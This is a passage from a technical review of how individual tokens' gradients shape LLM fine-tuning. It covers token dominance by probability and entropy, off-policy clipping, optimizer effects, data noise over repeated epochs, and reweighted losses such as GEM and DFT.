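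*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses the term in another way, for reinforcement learning that includes answers written by a teacher model. In that setting, the objective multiplies the gradient by the token's probability, so the gold entry of the logit gradient has size p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. Because p(1 − p) is about 0.01 both at p = 0.99 and at p = 0.01, unlikely teacher tokens are starved of gradient. The paper's method removes the extra factor, which plain cross-entropy does not have.

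### Updating one group at a time

Yang and colleagues tested dominance most directly, in the same logic-puzzle experiments where they measured parameter gradients. They made three separate updates, using all the tokens in a batch, only the tokens with probability below 0.25, and only those above 0.75. They call the groups quartiles, but the boundaries are fixed probabilities, so the groups differ in size. After each update, they recorded the change in every token's probability, and they averaged the results over ten batches.

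The low-probability tokens dominated in the third sense. The update with only these tokens produced nearly the same pattern of changes as the full update, while the update with only high-probability tokens produced a very different one. The probabilities of the high-probability tokens even changed more in the update that excluded those tokens than in the update that used only them.

They also checked whether token probabilities moved in the intended direction. In reinforcement learning, tokens from the better answers should become more probable. Slightly fewer than half of those that already had a probability above 0.75 did so after a full update, which is no better than chance. The gradients of the other tokens seem to have outweighed theirs.

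Low-probability tokens can dominate a single step without being enough to train on. When Yang and colleagues masked the high-probability tokens for a whole training run, performance dropped significantly. In another experiment, they split each update in two. Training on the low-probability tokens first and the high-probability tokens second worked better than ordinary training, but with the order reversed, training collapsed after the fourth epoch. One possible explanation is that the low-probability tokens disturb predictions the model already gets right, and the high-probability tokens repair some of the damage if they come afterward.

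When training on one group of tokens gives similar results to training on the whole batch, the group also needs to be compared with a random one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on a random 20% of tokens and reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for all tokens. In a second set of runs, the average test score was 34.4 both with all tokens and with only high-entropy tokens, and 33.7 with a random 20%. These differences are within the variation between runs. Since a random sample nearly matches the full result, matching it with high-entropy tokens is weak evidence that those tokens were responsible for it.

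Training can affect tokens left out of the loss in supervised learning as well as in reinforcement learning. In *CHERRY* (2026), supervised training on at most 19% of the positions in ordinary text also lowered the loss at positions excluded from the training loss. The paper attributes this to connections between positions, not to anything special about the selected ones.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is more informative than a comparison of final scores because it contrasts two groups and looks at individual probabilities. Its main limitation is that it covers single steps of plain gradient descent, while their full training runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

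### Size and direction in measured gradients

Li, Wu and colleagues also measured projection shares at many points in training. Each time, they sorted the tokens of each answer into ten equal groups, computed each group's gradient, and projected it onto the gradient of all the tokens.

However, they sorted tokens by attention entropy, not by the entropy H of the model distribution. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it produces a token. The correlation between the two entropies was −0.19 over 97,995 tokens, so the results don't measure how much high-H tokens contribute.

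The results show that no single group has to dominate throughout training. Groups with higher attention entropy often had larger projection shares, especially in the early and middle parts of training. The middle and lower groups still contributed noticeably, and they became more prominent at other stages.

The same experiments confirm that, in a real model, a group of tokens can have a large combined gradient that doesn't align closely with the full gradient. The 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy often had a large combined gradient, but for part of the training it pointed in a rather different direction from the full one. The gradient of the 20% with the lowest attention entropy started with a cosine of about 0.7 to the full gradient, which later declined. The gradient of a random 20% stayed closest to the full gradient. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained only on the tokens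 with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) groups tokens by probability and by entropy (H), then compares each group's gradient with the full gradient in reinforcement learning.

| Tokens | Gradient norm, relative to the full gradient | Average angle to the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
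| Probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |
| High entropy | 340% | 44.2° |

The norms add up to far more than 100%, so they are not shares. A group's norm can exceed the full gradient's norm if the program averages over only that group's tokens, or if other tokens cancel part of the group's gradient.

For each layer, the paper takes the 128 strongest input directions of each gradient and measures the angles between the two spaces they span. These angles ignore sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite would have angles of 0°. Small angles mean that two gradients involve similar input directions, but the gradients could still push the model in opposite ways.

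Given those limits, the table is stronger evidence that low-probability tokens dominate the batch than that high-entropy tokens do. Both groups have large gradients, but the gradient from high-entropy tokens is no closer in direction to the full gradient than the gradient from high-probability tokens is. This fits the formula for a single token's gradient, which depends directly on the gold token's probability and on entropy only through that probability.

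### How off-policy data reverse the result

The same paper found that the dominant group can change during reinforcement learning. The algorithm usually generates a batch of answers and makes several updates with them. After the first update, the answers are off-policy, meaning they came from a slightly outdated version of the model. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. If the ratio has already moved too far in the direction the update favors, the algorithm drops the token's gradient, which is called clipping.

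Clipping affects low-probability tokens most. If the upper limit on the ratio is 1.2, a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 exceeds it, with a ratio of 1.3. A token that starts at 0.9 can never exceed the limit, because even a probability of 1 gives a ratio of only 1.11. According to the paper's derivation, the variance of the ratio should grow with (1 − p)², and a fit to measured ratios gave an exponent of 1.90. In one off-policy run, the algorithm clipped 35–50% of tokens with a probability below 0.4 but only 5–15% of those above 0.8.

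In Qwen2.5-7B, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability tokens when the data were nearly on-policy. As the data grew more off-policy, the contribution of low-probability tokens fell sharply and high-probability tokens came to dominate. The paper uses this shift to reconcile two approaches. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch of answers and wanted to limit the influence of low-probability tokens, while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* made 16 updates per batch and trained only on high-entropy tokens.

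The explanation of the reversal is convincing, but a larger gradient didn't reliably make a group of tokens more useful to train on. On mathematics, with two updates per batch, training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average score of 35.4, and training on the other 80% gave 35.6. With 16 updates, the scores were 35.0 and 30.1, so the low-entropy tokens did worse even though high-probability tokens had the larger gradients in that setting. On questions about tables, the same model did better with the low-entropy tokens in both settings.

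SFT has no probability ratio and doesn't clip single tokens, so a gold token with a probability of 0.01 keeps its full gradient. SFT answers are entirely off-policy because they come from another writer, but that doesn't mean that high-probability tokens dominate in SFT too.

All of these measurements come from reinforcement learning, and a search found no direct measurement in SFT. Diao and colleagues mapped gradient sizes in SFT, but only for individual tokens. A direct test would group the tokens in an SFT batch by entropy H, compute each group's gradient, and project it onto the total gradient. This would require one extra backward pass per group.

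Such a test would probably show that high-entropy tokens are less dominant in SFT than in reinforcement learning, though it is unclear by how much. In reinforcement learning, a phrase that appears in both better and worse answers receives updates that partly cancel. SFT raises the probability of every gold token, which should make the gradients of common, easy tokens point in more similar directions. SFT data also contain more confident conflicts, which have large gradients at low entropy.

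### What the optimizer changes

The discussion so far assumes that the update is a step in the direction of −G. Real training modifies G before updating the parameters, and some of these modifications affect which tokens dominate the update.

Clipping by global norm, unlike the clipping of single tokens, acts on the whole batch gradient G. If the norm of G exceeds a chosen limit, the training program scales G down to that limit. Every token's gradient shrinks in the same proportion, so the norm shares and projection shares within the batch stay the same. Clipping can change the balance between batches, because a batch with many hard tokens is more likely to exceed the limit.

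Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A parameter whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large. Sign descent, a simpler related method, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

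In the 1,000-token example, suppose that the 800 easy tokens all push on one parameter, while each of the 200 hard tokens pushes on a parameter of its own. The gradient is then 8 for the shared parameter and 0.6 for each of the others. Plain gradient descent improves the losses of the easy and hard groups in the ratio 64 to 72, so the hard tokens account for 53% of the improvement. Sign descent moves all 201 parameters equally, which changes the ratio to 8 to 120 and raises the hard tokens' share to 94%.

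If each easy token also has its own parameter, the effect reverses. Plain gradient descent then improves the losses in the ratio 0.08 to 72, and sign descent again improves them in the ratio 8 to 120. Sign descent therefore raises the easy tokens' share of the improvement from 0.1% to 6%, and the easy tokens account for 800 of the 1,000 parameters that move. In a real network, most parameters receive gradients from both groups, and sign descent moves each parameter in the direction set by the group whose gradients have the larger sum there.

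*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (Yadav, Xie and Li, 2026) compares how gradient descent and sign descent learn common and rare tokens. Its simplest model ignores context and learns only token frequencies, which fall off as they do in natural language. The paper proves that plain gradient descent learns the rare tokens slowly because their logits receive tiny updates. Sign descent moves the logits of rare and common tokens at comparable rates. For a vocabulary of d tokens, the upper bound on the error after T steps is proportional to d/T for gradient descent and, apart from smaller factors, to (log d)²/T for sign descent. Dividing the whole gradient by its norm, which resembles clipping by global norm, did not remove the dependence on d.

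They saw the same pattern when training a one-layer Transformer on newspaper text. Plain gradient descent left the loss high on the rarest tokens, while sign descent reduced it for tokens of every frequency. This is better evidence that common tokens hinder learning on rare ones than anything in Shen and colleagues' argument, but the effect occurs mainly with plain gradient descent. Adam also did much better than gradient descent in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, although they say existing theory can't yet explain why.

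They grouped tokens by frequency and trained from scratch, so their results don't establish the balance between high-entropy and low-entropy tokens in fine-tuning. The results do show that a projection share computed from the raw gradient can be misleading when the optimizer is Adam. A better measure would project each group's gradient onto the step Adam actually takes.

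## Why small datasets matter

Liu, Sun and colleagues' sixth premise is that having few examples worsens the dominance of uncertain tokens, but none of their formulas include dataset size. A gold token with probability 0.2 has the same logit gradient whether the dataset has 3,000 answers or three million. Dataset size can therefore matter only through how gradients add up over many answers and epochs. That depends on the data distribution q, which their analysis leaves out.

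### Mismatch and noise

Suppose the source of the answers chooses token k at some position with probability q(k). The average squared norm of the logit gradient over these choices is

E‖g‖² = Σ_k q(k) · (1 − 2π(k) + ‖π‖²) = 1 − 2 Σ_k q(k)π(k) + ‖π‖²

where ‖π‖² is a shorter way to write the collision probability Σ π(v)². Adding and subtracting ‖q‖² turns this into

E‖g‖² = ‖π − q‖² + (1 − ‖q‖²)

The mismatch, ‖π − q‖², is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the source's. It is also the squared length of the average gradient, π − q, and training can bring it to zero. The noise, 1 − ‖q‖², is the chance that two independent answers from the source have different tokens at this position. It doesn't depend on π, so it remains even in a perfect model.

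If the dataset has n independent answers for exactly the same preceding text, their average gradient ḡ keeps the whole mismatch but only a fraction of the noise:

E‖ḡ‖² = ‖π − q‖² + (1 − ‖q‖²)/n

In the earlier example, the model gives the five tokens A to E probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. If the source has the same probabilities, the mean gradient is zero and the model has nothing to learn. But the gradient from one answer still has an expected squared norm of 0.70, as in the earlier calculation under π, and the average gradient over 100 answers has an expected squared norm of 0.007. The table adds two other sources.

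| Source of the answers | Mismatch | Noise with 1 answer | Noise with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as the model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| C half the time, otherwise like the model | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| Always C | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the dataset has only one answer, which continues with C. The gradient is the same for all three sources, with a squared norm of 0.90, and so is the model's entropy. From one answer, we can't tell whether C is what the model should learn or occurred by chance.

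### One answer, many epochs

Cross-entropy is a sound way to learn a distribution when the loss is averaged over many answers. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) points out that minimizing the average loss over everything the source might write is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution π close to the source's distribution q. But this holds for a training set only if it has many samples. Pretraining comes close to this, while SFT usually has too few answers for tasks that allow many good ones.

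Even with several answers to the same prompt, a dataset has few examples of what follows any particular text, because two answers share their preceding text only until the first token where they differ. A hundred tokens into a worked solution, the exact preceding text will almost always occur only once in the whole dataset. The loss at that position is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to the one observed token, even if the source would have chosen that token only one time in five.

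A second epoch adds no information about the source because it repeats the same gold tokens. If the model stayed fixed, eight fresh answers at the five-token position would give gradients that partly cancel, and the expected squared length of their sum would be 8 × 0.70, or 5.6. Eight passes over a single answer would give gradients that all point the same way, so the expected squared length would be 64 × 0.70, or about 45.

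In actual training, the gradients shrink as the model changes. The next table shows the five-token position with C as the gold token, with one gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the logits each epoch. The last column compares its gradient with that of the confident position from earlier sections, where the gold token starts at probability 0.97 and gets the same training.

| Epochs completed | Gold probability p | Entropy H | Norm of g | Ratio to the confident position |
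|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.44 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 4 |

(Real training moves shared parameters, so the pace would differ from one position to another.)

In a batch with 200 such uncertain positions and 800 confident ones, the uncertain positions initially account for 99.5% of the total squared gradient norm. After eight epochs on the same answers, the total is 56 times smaller and their share is 83%. Their share would stay above 99% if training kept using new answers from a source that matched the model's distribution at the uncertain positions and always chose the model's most likely token at the confident ones. Each new gold token at an uncertain position would then be as unpredictable as the last.

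This example does not support the sixth premise as a statement about gradient shares. Repeating a small dataset reduces the uncertain tokens' share of the gradient, at least when the confident positions include no conflicts. However, the lasting effect of their gradients is worse when there is little data. The noise from many fresh answers is large in every batch but mostly cancels over the run, while the noise from a few repeated answers accumulates until the model has memorized them.

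### Studies of repeated epochs

A figure in an appendix by Liu, Sun and colleagues shows the expected rise in gold-token probabilities. It colors each token of one reference solution by the probability that Qwen3-4B gave it after different kinds of training. After ordinary SFT, nearly all the tokens had high probabilities, while EKSFT left more variation. The figure covers only one solution, and because it compares finished models, it doesn't show how the probabilities changed from epoch to epoch.

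Liu, Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples for five epochs. When they trained only on tokens with a gold probability below 0.1, scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, peaked early and then fell between the third and fifth epochs. They attribute the fall to overfitting on replaceable wording, which fits the noise account. However, their method selects tokens by the current model's probabilities, and if this experiment did the same, training skipped each token once its probability passed 0.1. The model would then never have fully memorized those tokens, and the decline may have more to do with leaving out all the others.

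*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence against a simple noise account. It studies SFT on long written-out reasoning and finds that, for a fixed number of updates, more epochs on a smaller dataset did substantially better than fewer epochs on a larger one. This held across all the models, tests and data sources in the study. If accumulated noise were the main influence on test scores, the models trained on the larger dataset should have scored higher.

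According to the paper, the mechanism is poorly understood. One possible explanation is that the noise is real but reduces accuracy only slightly. If "multiply both sides by" and "multiply both sides of" lead to equally good solutions, a model that has memorized one of them can still solve the problem. Repetition may also help the model learn what all the answers have in common, such as checking intermediate results, which is part of the mismatch. The noise would then reduce the variety of the model's answers but not the accuracy of a single answer. To test this, researchers could measure entropy and pass@k on the same runs.

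The paper also recommends training token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks first, as a signal for when to stop adding epochs. In the five-token example, C ranks first after one epoch, with a probability of 0.43. Token accuracy can therefore reach its maximum well before the probabilities of the training tokens approach 1, and stopping there leaves some probability for alternative tokens.

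Another approach limits how far each update can move the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports that the method kept prolonged training stable without entropy collapse and matched ordinary SFT on the target tasks. But in the low-data comparison by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the same method barely changed Qwen3-8B's average accuracy, so the limit can also prevent useful learning.

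### What more answers average out

A larger dataset helps even if every long context in it is unique, because similar contexts share parameters. When two positions have nearly the same hidden state, their gradients in the output matrix combine almost as if the preceding text were identical. For example, if thousands of solutions contain a sentence that starts with "Now," and describes dividing both sides of an equation, the model can learn from them how often "divide", "let" or "we" comes next in the source.

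A small dataset exposes the model to noise mainly in rare situations, because the noise in common ones averages out quickly. Suppose a certain kind of position occurs 100 times in 3,000 answers, and the source has the five-token probabilities there. The noise in the average gradient is then 0.007. Training on the same answers for eight epochs doesn't change this, while one epoch on 24,000 different answers, which takes the same number of updates, reduces it to 0.0009. Both values are negligible. For a kind of position that occurs once in 3,000 answers, the noise is 0.70 with the smaller dataset and 0.09 with the larger one.

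Some details never average out completely. A page number depends on the specific citation, so the model can learn from other answers only that some digit belongs there. It has to memorize the particular digit, and a large enough model can do that if the page number appears often enough in training. A large dataset helps here only because training passes over each page number once instead of eight times.

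More answers from the same source don't remove that source's habits. If one model wrote all the answers and nearly always begins with the same phrase, more data will only give a more precise estimate of that habit. The decomposition separates what is learnable from what is accidental, so the mismatch includes unwanted habits like this one along with everything useful in the answers.

### What happens to the alternatives

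If fine-tuning turns accidental choices into near certainties, the model's answers should become less varied. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 61,135 chat examples for three epochs. They measured diversity as 100 minus Self-BLEU, a score for how much a model's answers to the same question overlap in wording. The fine-tuned model scored 71.1, a fairly small drop from the 73.6 scored by the pretrained model with five examples in its prompt.

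Their remedy, GEM, starts from a different reading of the logit gradient. In cross-entropy, every other token v gives up an amount π(v) of its logit to the gold token. GEM replaces π with a sharper distribution s, so the gradient becomes

g = s − e_y, with s(v) proportional to π(v)^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and the main experiments use β = 0.7. As β approaches 0, the gold token gains probability only from the model's most probable token, and the update stops once the gold token is itself the most probable.

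For the five tokens with C as gold, GEM's first gradient is (0.47, 0.31, −0.83, 0.05, 0.01). It pushes A down more than cross-entropy does, and the rare tokens D and E less. The difference between the two losses is bigger later in training. When C has reached 0.90, as in the last row of the epoch table, the gradient on its logit has magnitude 0.10 under cross-entropy and only 0.026 under GEM. But if β is above 0, GEM's gradient also vanishes only at p = 1, so in a context with one observed answer, GEM greatly slows memorization but still pushes that answer's probability toward 1.

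After training, average entropy on 1,000 held-out examples was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5 to 82.5 without changing single-attempt accuracy. Average scores on six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy. The gain on chat questions faded as β rose toward 1, which is good evidence that the sharper distribution was responsible for the gain.

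GEM's diversity score was 75.4, higher than the pretrained model's 73.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples in the prompt restricted the pretrained model, but GEM also tends to flatten distributions. Even with unlimited answers from the five-token source, GEM with β = 0.7 would converge to about (0.35, 0.28, 0.21, 0.11, 0.04), more than doubling the probability of E.

This may explain why GEM did worse on mathematics in *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026), which fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GEM's answers overlapped less than those from cross-entropy, with a Self-BLEU of 38.5 against 43.1, but its average score on eight mathematics tests was lower, at 20.6 against 22.3. The gap widened to 32.7 against 35.7 after reinforcement learning, so the extra variety from SFT did not give reinforcement learning a better start.

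Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity is worth encouraging only where several continuations make sense. They add a penalty of (p − ½)² at the 30% of positions where the model's top two tokens have the least combined probability. At p = 0.90, this reduces the gradient on the gold logit from 0.10 to 0.028, about the same as GEM, but does not change the gradient at other positions. After reinforcement learning, Llama scored 37.7, compared with 35.1 when the penalty applied everywhere. The score dropped to 35.7, the same as with cross-entropy, when the penalty applied to 20% or 50% of positions.

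Wang, Bi and colleagues found near-even distributions in pretrained models, which show why the kind of position matters. They measure the effective number of choices both as e^H and as one over the collision probability. When both are close to a whole number k, the model has about k equally likely options. If the source also chooses evenly among those options, the noise is 1 − 1/k, or 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. The noise is therefore largest at arbitrary digits, where the model can learn least from the gold token.

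Researchers took every alternative token that the original model had given a probability of at least 5% and counted how many fell below 0.1% after SFT. Cross-entropy training on 61,000 chat examples pushed between 3.7% and 13.3% of them below 0.1%, compared with between 0.8% and 1.8% for LP-SFT. The researchers measured this on mathematics solutions that the original models had written, so the sharpening had spread to text outside the training set. Still, at least 86% of the alternatives kept a probability of 0.1% or more after cross-entropy training.

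Protecting alternatives did not always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy beat LP-SFT on MATH-500, both for single attempts (10.8 against 9.4) and for pass@16 (45.8 against 42.0). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger pretrained models have alternatives more worth keeping, which is plausible because preserving a weak model's preferences also preserves its mistakes.

These experiments used between 20,000 and about 100,000 examples, and they show that cross-entropy can reduce diversity even on fairly large datasets. None of them varied the size of the dataset, so they don't show whether the loss of diversity grows as the dataset shrinks.

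### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The distinction between mismatch and noise resembles an older one in statistics between epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) estimate both for individual tokens. They run the model many times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The average entropy of the runs' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction, minus that average entropy, measures epistemic uncertainty.

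Suppose two ensemble members each give "by" and "of" a probability of 0.5. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 0.69 nats and the epistemic part is zero. If one member instead gives 0.99 to "by" and the other gives 0.99 to "of", their averaged prediction is the same, but the aleatoric part is only 0.06 nats and the epistemic part is 0.64. The epistemic part comes from the members' disagreement, which more data could reduce.

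Across several models, Liu, Benjamin and Zador found that entropy tracked aleatoric uncertainty more closely, while loss tracked epistemic uncertainty. This supports half of the argument for masking, because it suggests that high-entropy tokens are more likely to be noisy. It is also evidence against treating high loss and high entropy as interchangeable signs of a harmful token.

They then trained small models on only the 25% of tokens with the highest loss. This beat ordinary SFT on tasks like those in the training data, and did so more consistently than selecting tokens by entropy. Performance on other tasks got worse, and they had to add a second loss on the remaining tokens to repair it. High-loss tokens seem to contain much of what a model can learn from a dataset, along with much that doesn't transfer to other tasks.

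The best choice of tokens may also change during training. In a toy linear regression, it was best to reduce epistemic uncertainty while far from the solution and to avoid noisy data when close to it. This follows from the decomposition, since the mismatch shrinks during training and the noise does not. A toy image-classification experiment is reported to confirm the pattern, but the description of it gives the opposite order, with low-noise examples mattering first and high-epistemic ones later, so the timing is unsettled even in toy problems.

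A committee can also fail to detect a confident conflict, because all its members may agree on the same wrong token. Both kinds of uncertainty are then close to zero, although the mismatch with the source can be near its maximum of 2. Disagreement within a model is evidence about what the model has learned, and only indirectly about how far it is from q.

### Three answers instead of one

If the noise account is correct, training on three independent answers per prompt instead of one should cut the noise to a third wherever the answers share their preceding text, and the fine-tuned model should improve. Liu, Wu and colleagues tried this as a pilot for their own method. Three reference answers gave small gains on some reasoning tests, including MATH-500, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following,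 models trained on one answer and on three both did worse than the original model.

Averaging requires some conflict between gradient directions, although such conflict has been blamed for making it hard for the model to converge. If one answer continues with A and another with C at the five-token position, their gradients have a cosine of −0.45. They partly cancel, which keeps the model closer to the source's real mixture. The training loss can't fall as low as with one answer, so training may look less successful even when it estimates q better.

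The result still counts against the noise account, which predicted a clear benefit, but less strongly than it first appears. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 0.6 points is about one question. Three complete answers to a prompt also share very little exact preceding text, because they diverge at the first different token. After that, any averaging happens through shared parameters, as it does between answers to different prompts. And if the pilot trained for one epoch, like the main experiments, it didn't include the repeated updates on the same answers that should cause most of the harm.

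A fairer test would compare training on one answer for six epochs with training on three answers for two epochs, so that both take the same number of updates. It should measure pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy.

### When the uncertain token is the lesson

The main objection to masking uncertain tokens is that the model may be able to learn something from them. A model that has never seen a company's product codes will be uncertain when it has to predict one, and so will a model that doesn't know which theorem to apply next. In such cases, the next token is nearly certain under the source distribution but not under the model's. The gradient therefore reflects a large mismatch and little noise, so it is useful whatever its size. Diao and colleagues keep the weight high at uncertain positions for this reason, so that the model can learn new patterns there.

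Some evidence suggests that most unpredictable tokens in reasoning data are replaceable wording. When Liu, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens in reference answers as essential to the reasoning or replaceable, most of the low-probability tokens were labeled replaceable. Yet GPQA-Diamond scores declined slightly as their method masked more low-probability tokens, probably because some were rare names and terms. They also warn that the assumption that low-probability tokens are mostly replaceable may not hold for creative writing.

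*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang et al., 2026) introduces CurioSFT, which encourages exploration at reasoning tokens and stabilizes factual ones during training. Wang and colleagues report gains over ordinary SFT of 2.5 points on tasks like those in training and 2.9 points on others. A threshold on entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in q and entropy depends only on π.

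The most direct way to tell them apart is to ask the source again. If another language model wrote the answers and uses the same vocabulary, a single pass over each answer gives q at every position, and the mismatch and noise follow exactly. If only samples are available, two independent continuations of the same text are enough for a rough estimate. The average dot product of their logit gradients equals the mismatch:

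E⟨π − e_y, π − e_y′⟩ = ‖π − q‖²

The noise averages out because the two choices are independent. One pair gives little information, but averaging over thousands of high-entropy positions would show how much of their gradient is useful.

When the answers come from people who can't write them again, held-out answers can be used instead. If training raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.90, as in the epoch table, the loss on the training answer falls from 1.61 to 0.11. The loss on the source's other answers in the same situation falls just as far if the source always writes C, but if the source matches the original five-token probabilities, the average loss on new answers rises from 1.33 to 2.73. Comparing training and held-out losses at the positions that were uncertain before fine-tuning would distinguish learning a pattern in the source's answers from memorizing a chance choice. Repeating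 the comparison after each epoch would show when training shifts from learning to memorizing.

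## Losses that change the weight of each token

Comparing training and held-out losses would show which uncertain tokens are worth learning, but most recent methods rely on the gold token's probability p instead. They change the loss so that improbable gold tokens produce smaller gradients than under cross-entropy. If the large gradients from these tokens are harmful, the modified losses should produce better models.

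### One error vector, many weights

Let the loss at a position be −F(p), where F is any increasing function of the gold probability. Raising the gold logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the logit of another token v changes it at the rate −p·π(v). By the chain rule, the logit gradient is

∇(−F(p)) = F′(p) · p · (π − e_y)

The vector π − e_y is the same as before, and the choice of F only sets its weight, w(p) = F′(p)·p. At a single position, F therefore changes the gradient's length but not its direction. For cross-entropy, F(p) = log p and F′(p) = 1/p, so the weight is 1 for every token. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give this rule for losses in general in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, although the gradient in their lemma has the opposite sign.

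Conversely, if a training program computes a weight w(p) and treats it as a constant during backpropagation, the gradient is that of a loss with F′(p) = w(p)/p. For example, multiplying each token's cross-entropy by 1 − p has the same effect as training on −log p + p. Reweighting cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to designing a new loss, as long as the weight depends only on p.

The table gives the size of the gold token's gradient entry, w(p)·(1 − p), for four choices of the weight w(p). Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) uses p. Focal loss, which comes from computer vision and concentrates training on hard cases, uses (1 − p)^γ, here with γ = 1. The threshold drops every token with p below 0.2.

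| Gold probability p | Cross-entropy | DFT | Focal-type | Threshold at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The values in DFT's column are symmetric around a probability of one half, where they are largest, so a token that the model considers almost impossible produces no larger a gradient than one it already predicts with near certainty. The focal-type weight instead strengthens cross-entropy's emphasis on tokens the model considers unlikely. In the one direct test, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, fine-tuned six models on 20,000 mathematics problems. The focal-type loss scored below ordinary SFT on all six, often by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.4 before fine-tuning,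 21.0 after ordinary SFT and 6.0 after training with the focal-type loss.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced DFT as a one-line change to the training program, which multiplies each token's loss by its gold probability. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, the extra factor cancels the division:

p · ∇log p = ∇p

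DFT therefore maximizes p, where SFT maximizes log p. The sum of p over an answer is the expected number of gold tokens the model would reproduce if it sampled one token at each position, given the preceding gold text. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 improves this objective as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas under cross-entropy the first change improves the objective 35 times as much as the second.

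The two objectives lead to different models even with unlimited data. Suppose the source of the answers chooses among tokens A to E with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches these probabilities, but the expected value of p is highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, because moving any probability to another token would lower it. So DFT pushes the model toward the source's most likely token at every position, and the model's entropy should collapse.

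Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics examples and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem on five tests.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

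These gains are large for a one-line code change. SFT raised the probabilities of nearly all the gold tokens, while DFT raised some and lowered others. The tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. This fits the idea that improbable tokens are often replaceable wording.

But part of the gain comes from how the tests sampled the answers. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A model that puts some probability on bad tokens will sometimes pick one, and a long solution gives it many chances to do so. A model with collapsed entropy rarely picks one, whether or not it is better at mathematics.

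Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH500 test, Wu and colleagues had found 43.8 for SFT and 64.9 for DFT. With greedy decoding, the scores were 61.6 for SFT and 59.2 for DFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that SFT is the better method at greedy decoding, and SFT scored higher in five of their six comparisons (three models on two mathematics tests). The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, which scored 65.4 after DFT and 53.4 after SFT. They also observed the entropy of the DFT models fall to nearly zero. DFT's gains at temperature 1 are real, because sampling a single answer is a legitimate way to use a model, but much of the gain reflects the model concentrating its probability on fewer tokens.

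### The factor 1/p

Wu and colleagues justify DFT with an argument that SFT contains a hidden weight of 1/p. Their argument treats the SFT gradient as an average over tokens drawn from the model. Imagine that training draws a token v from π, and makes an update only if v happens to be the gold token y. The average over many draws equals the SFT gradient if each match counts 1/π(v) times:

−∇log π(y) = Σ_v π(v) · (1[v = y] / π(v)) · (−∇log π(v))

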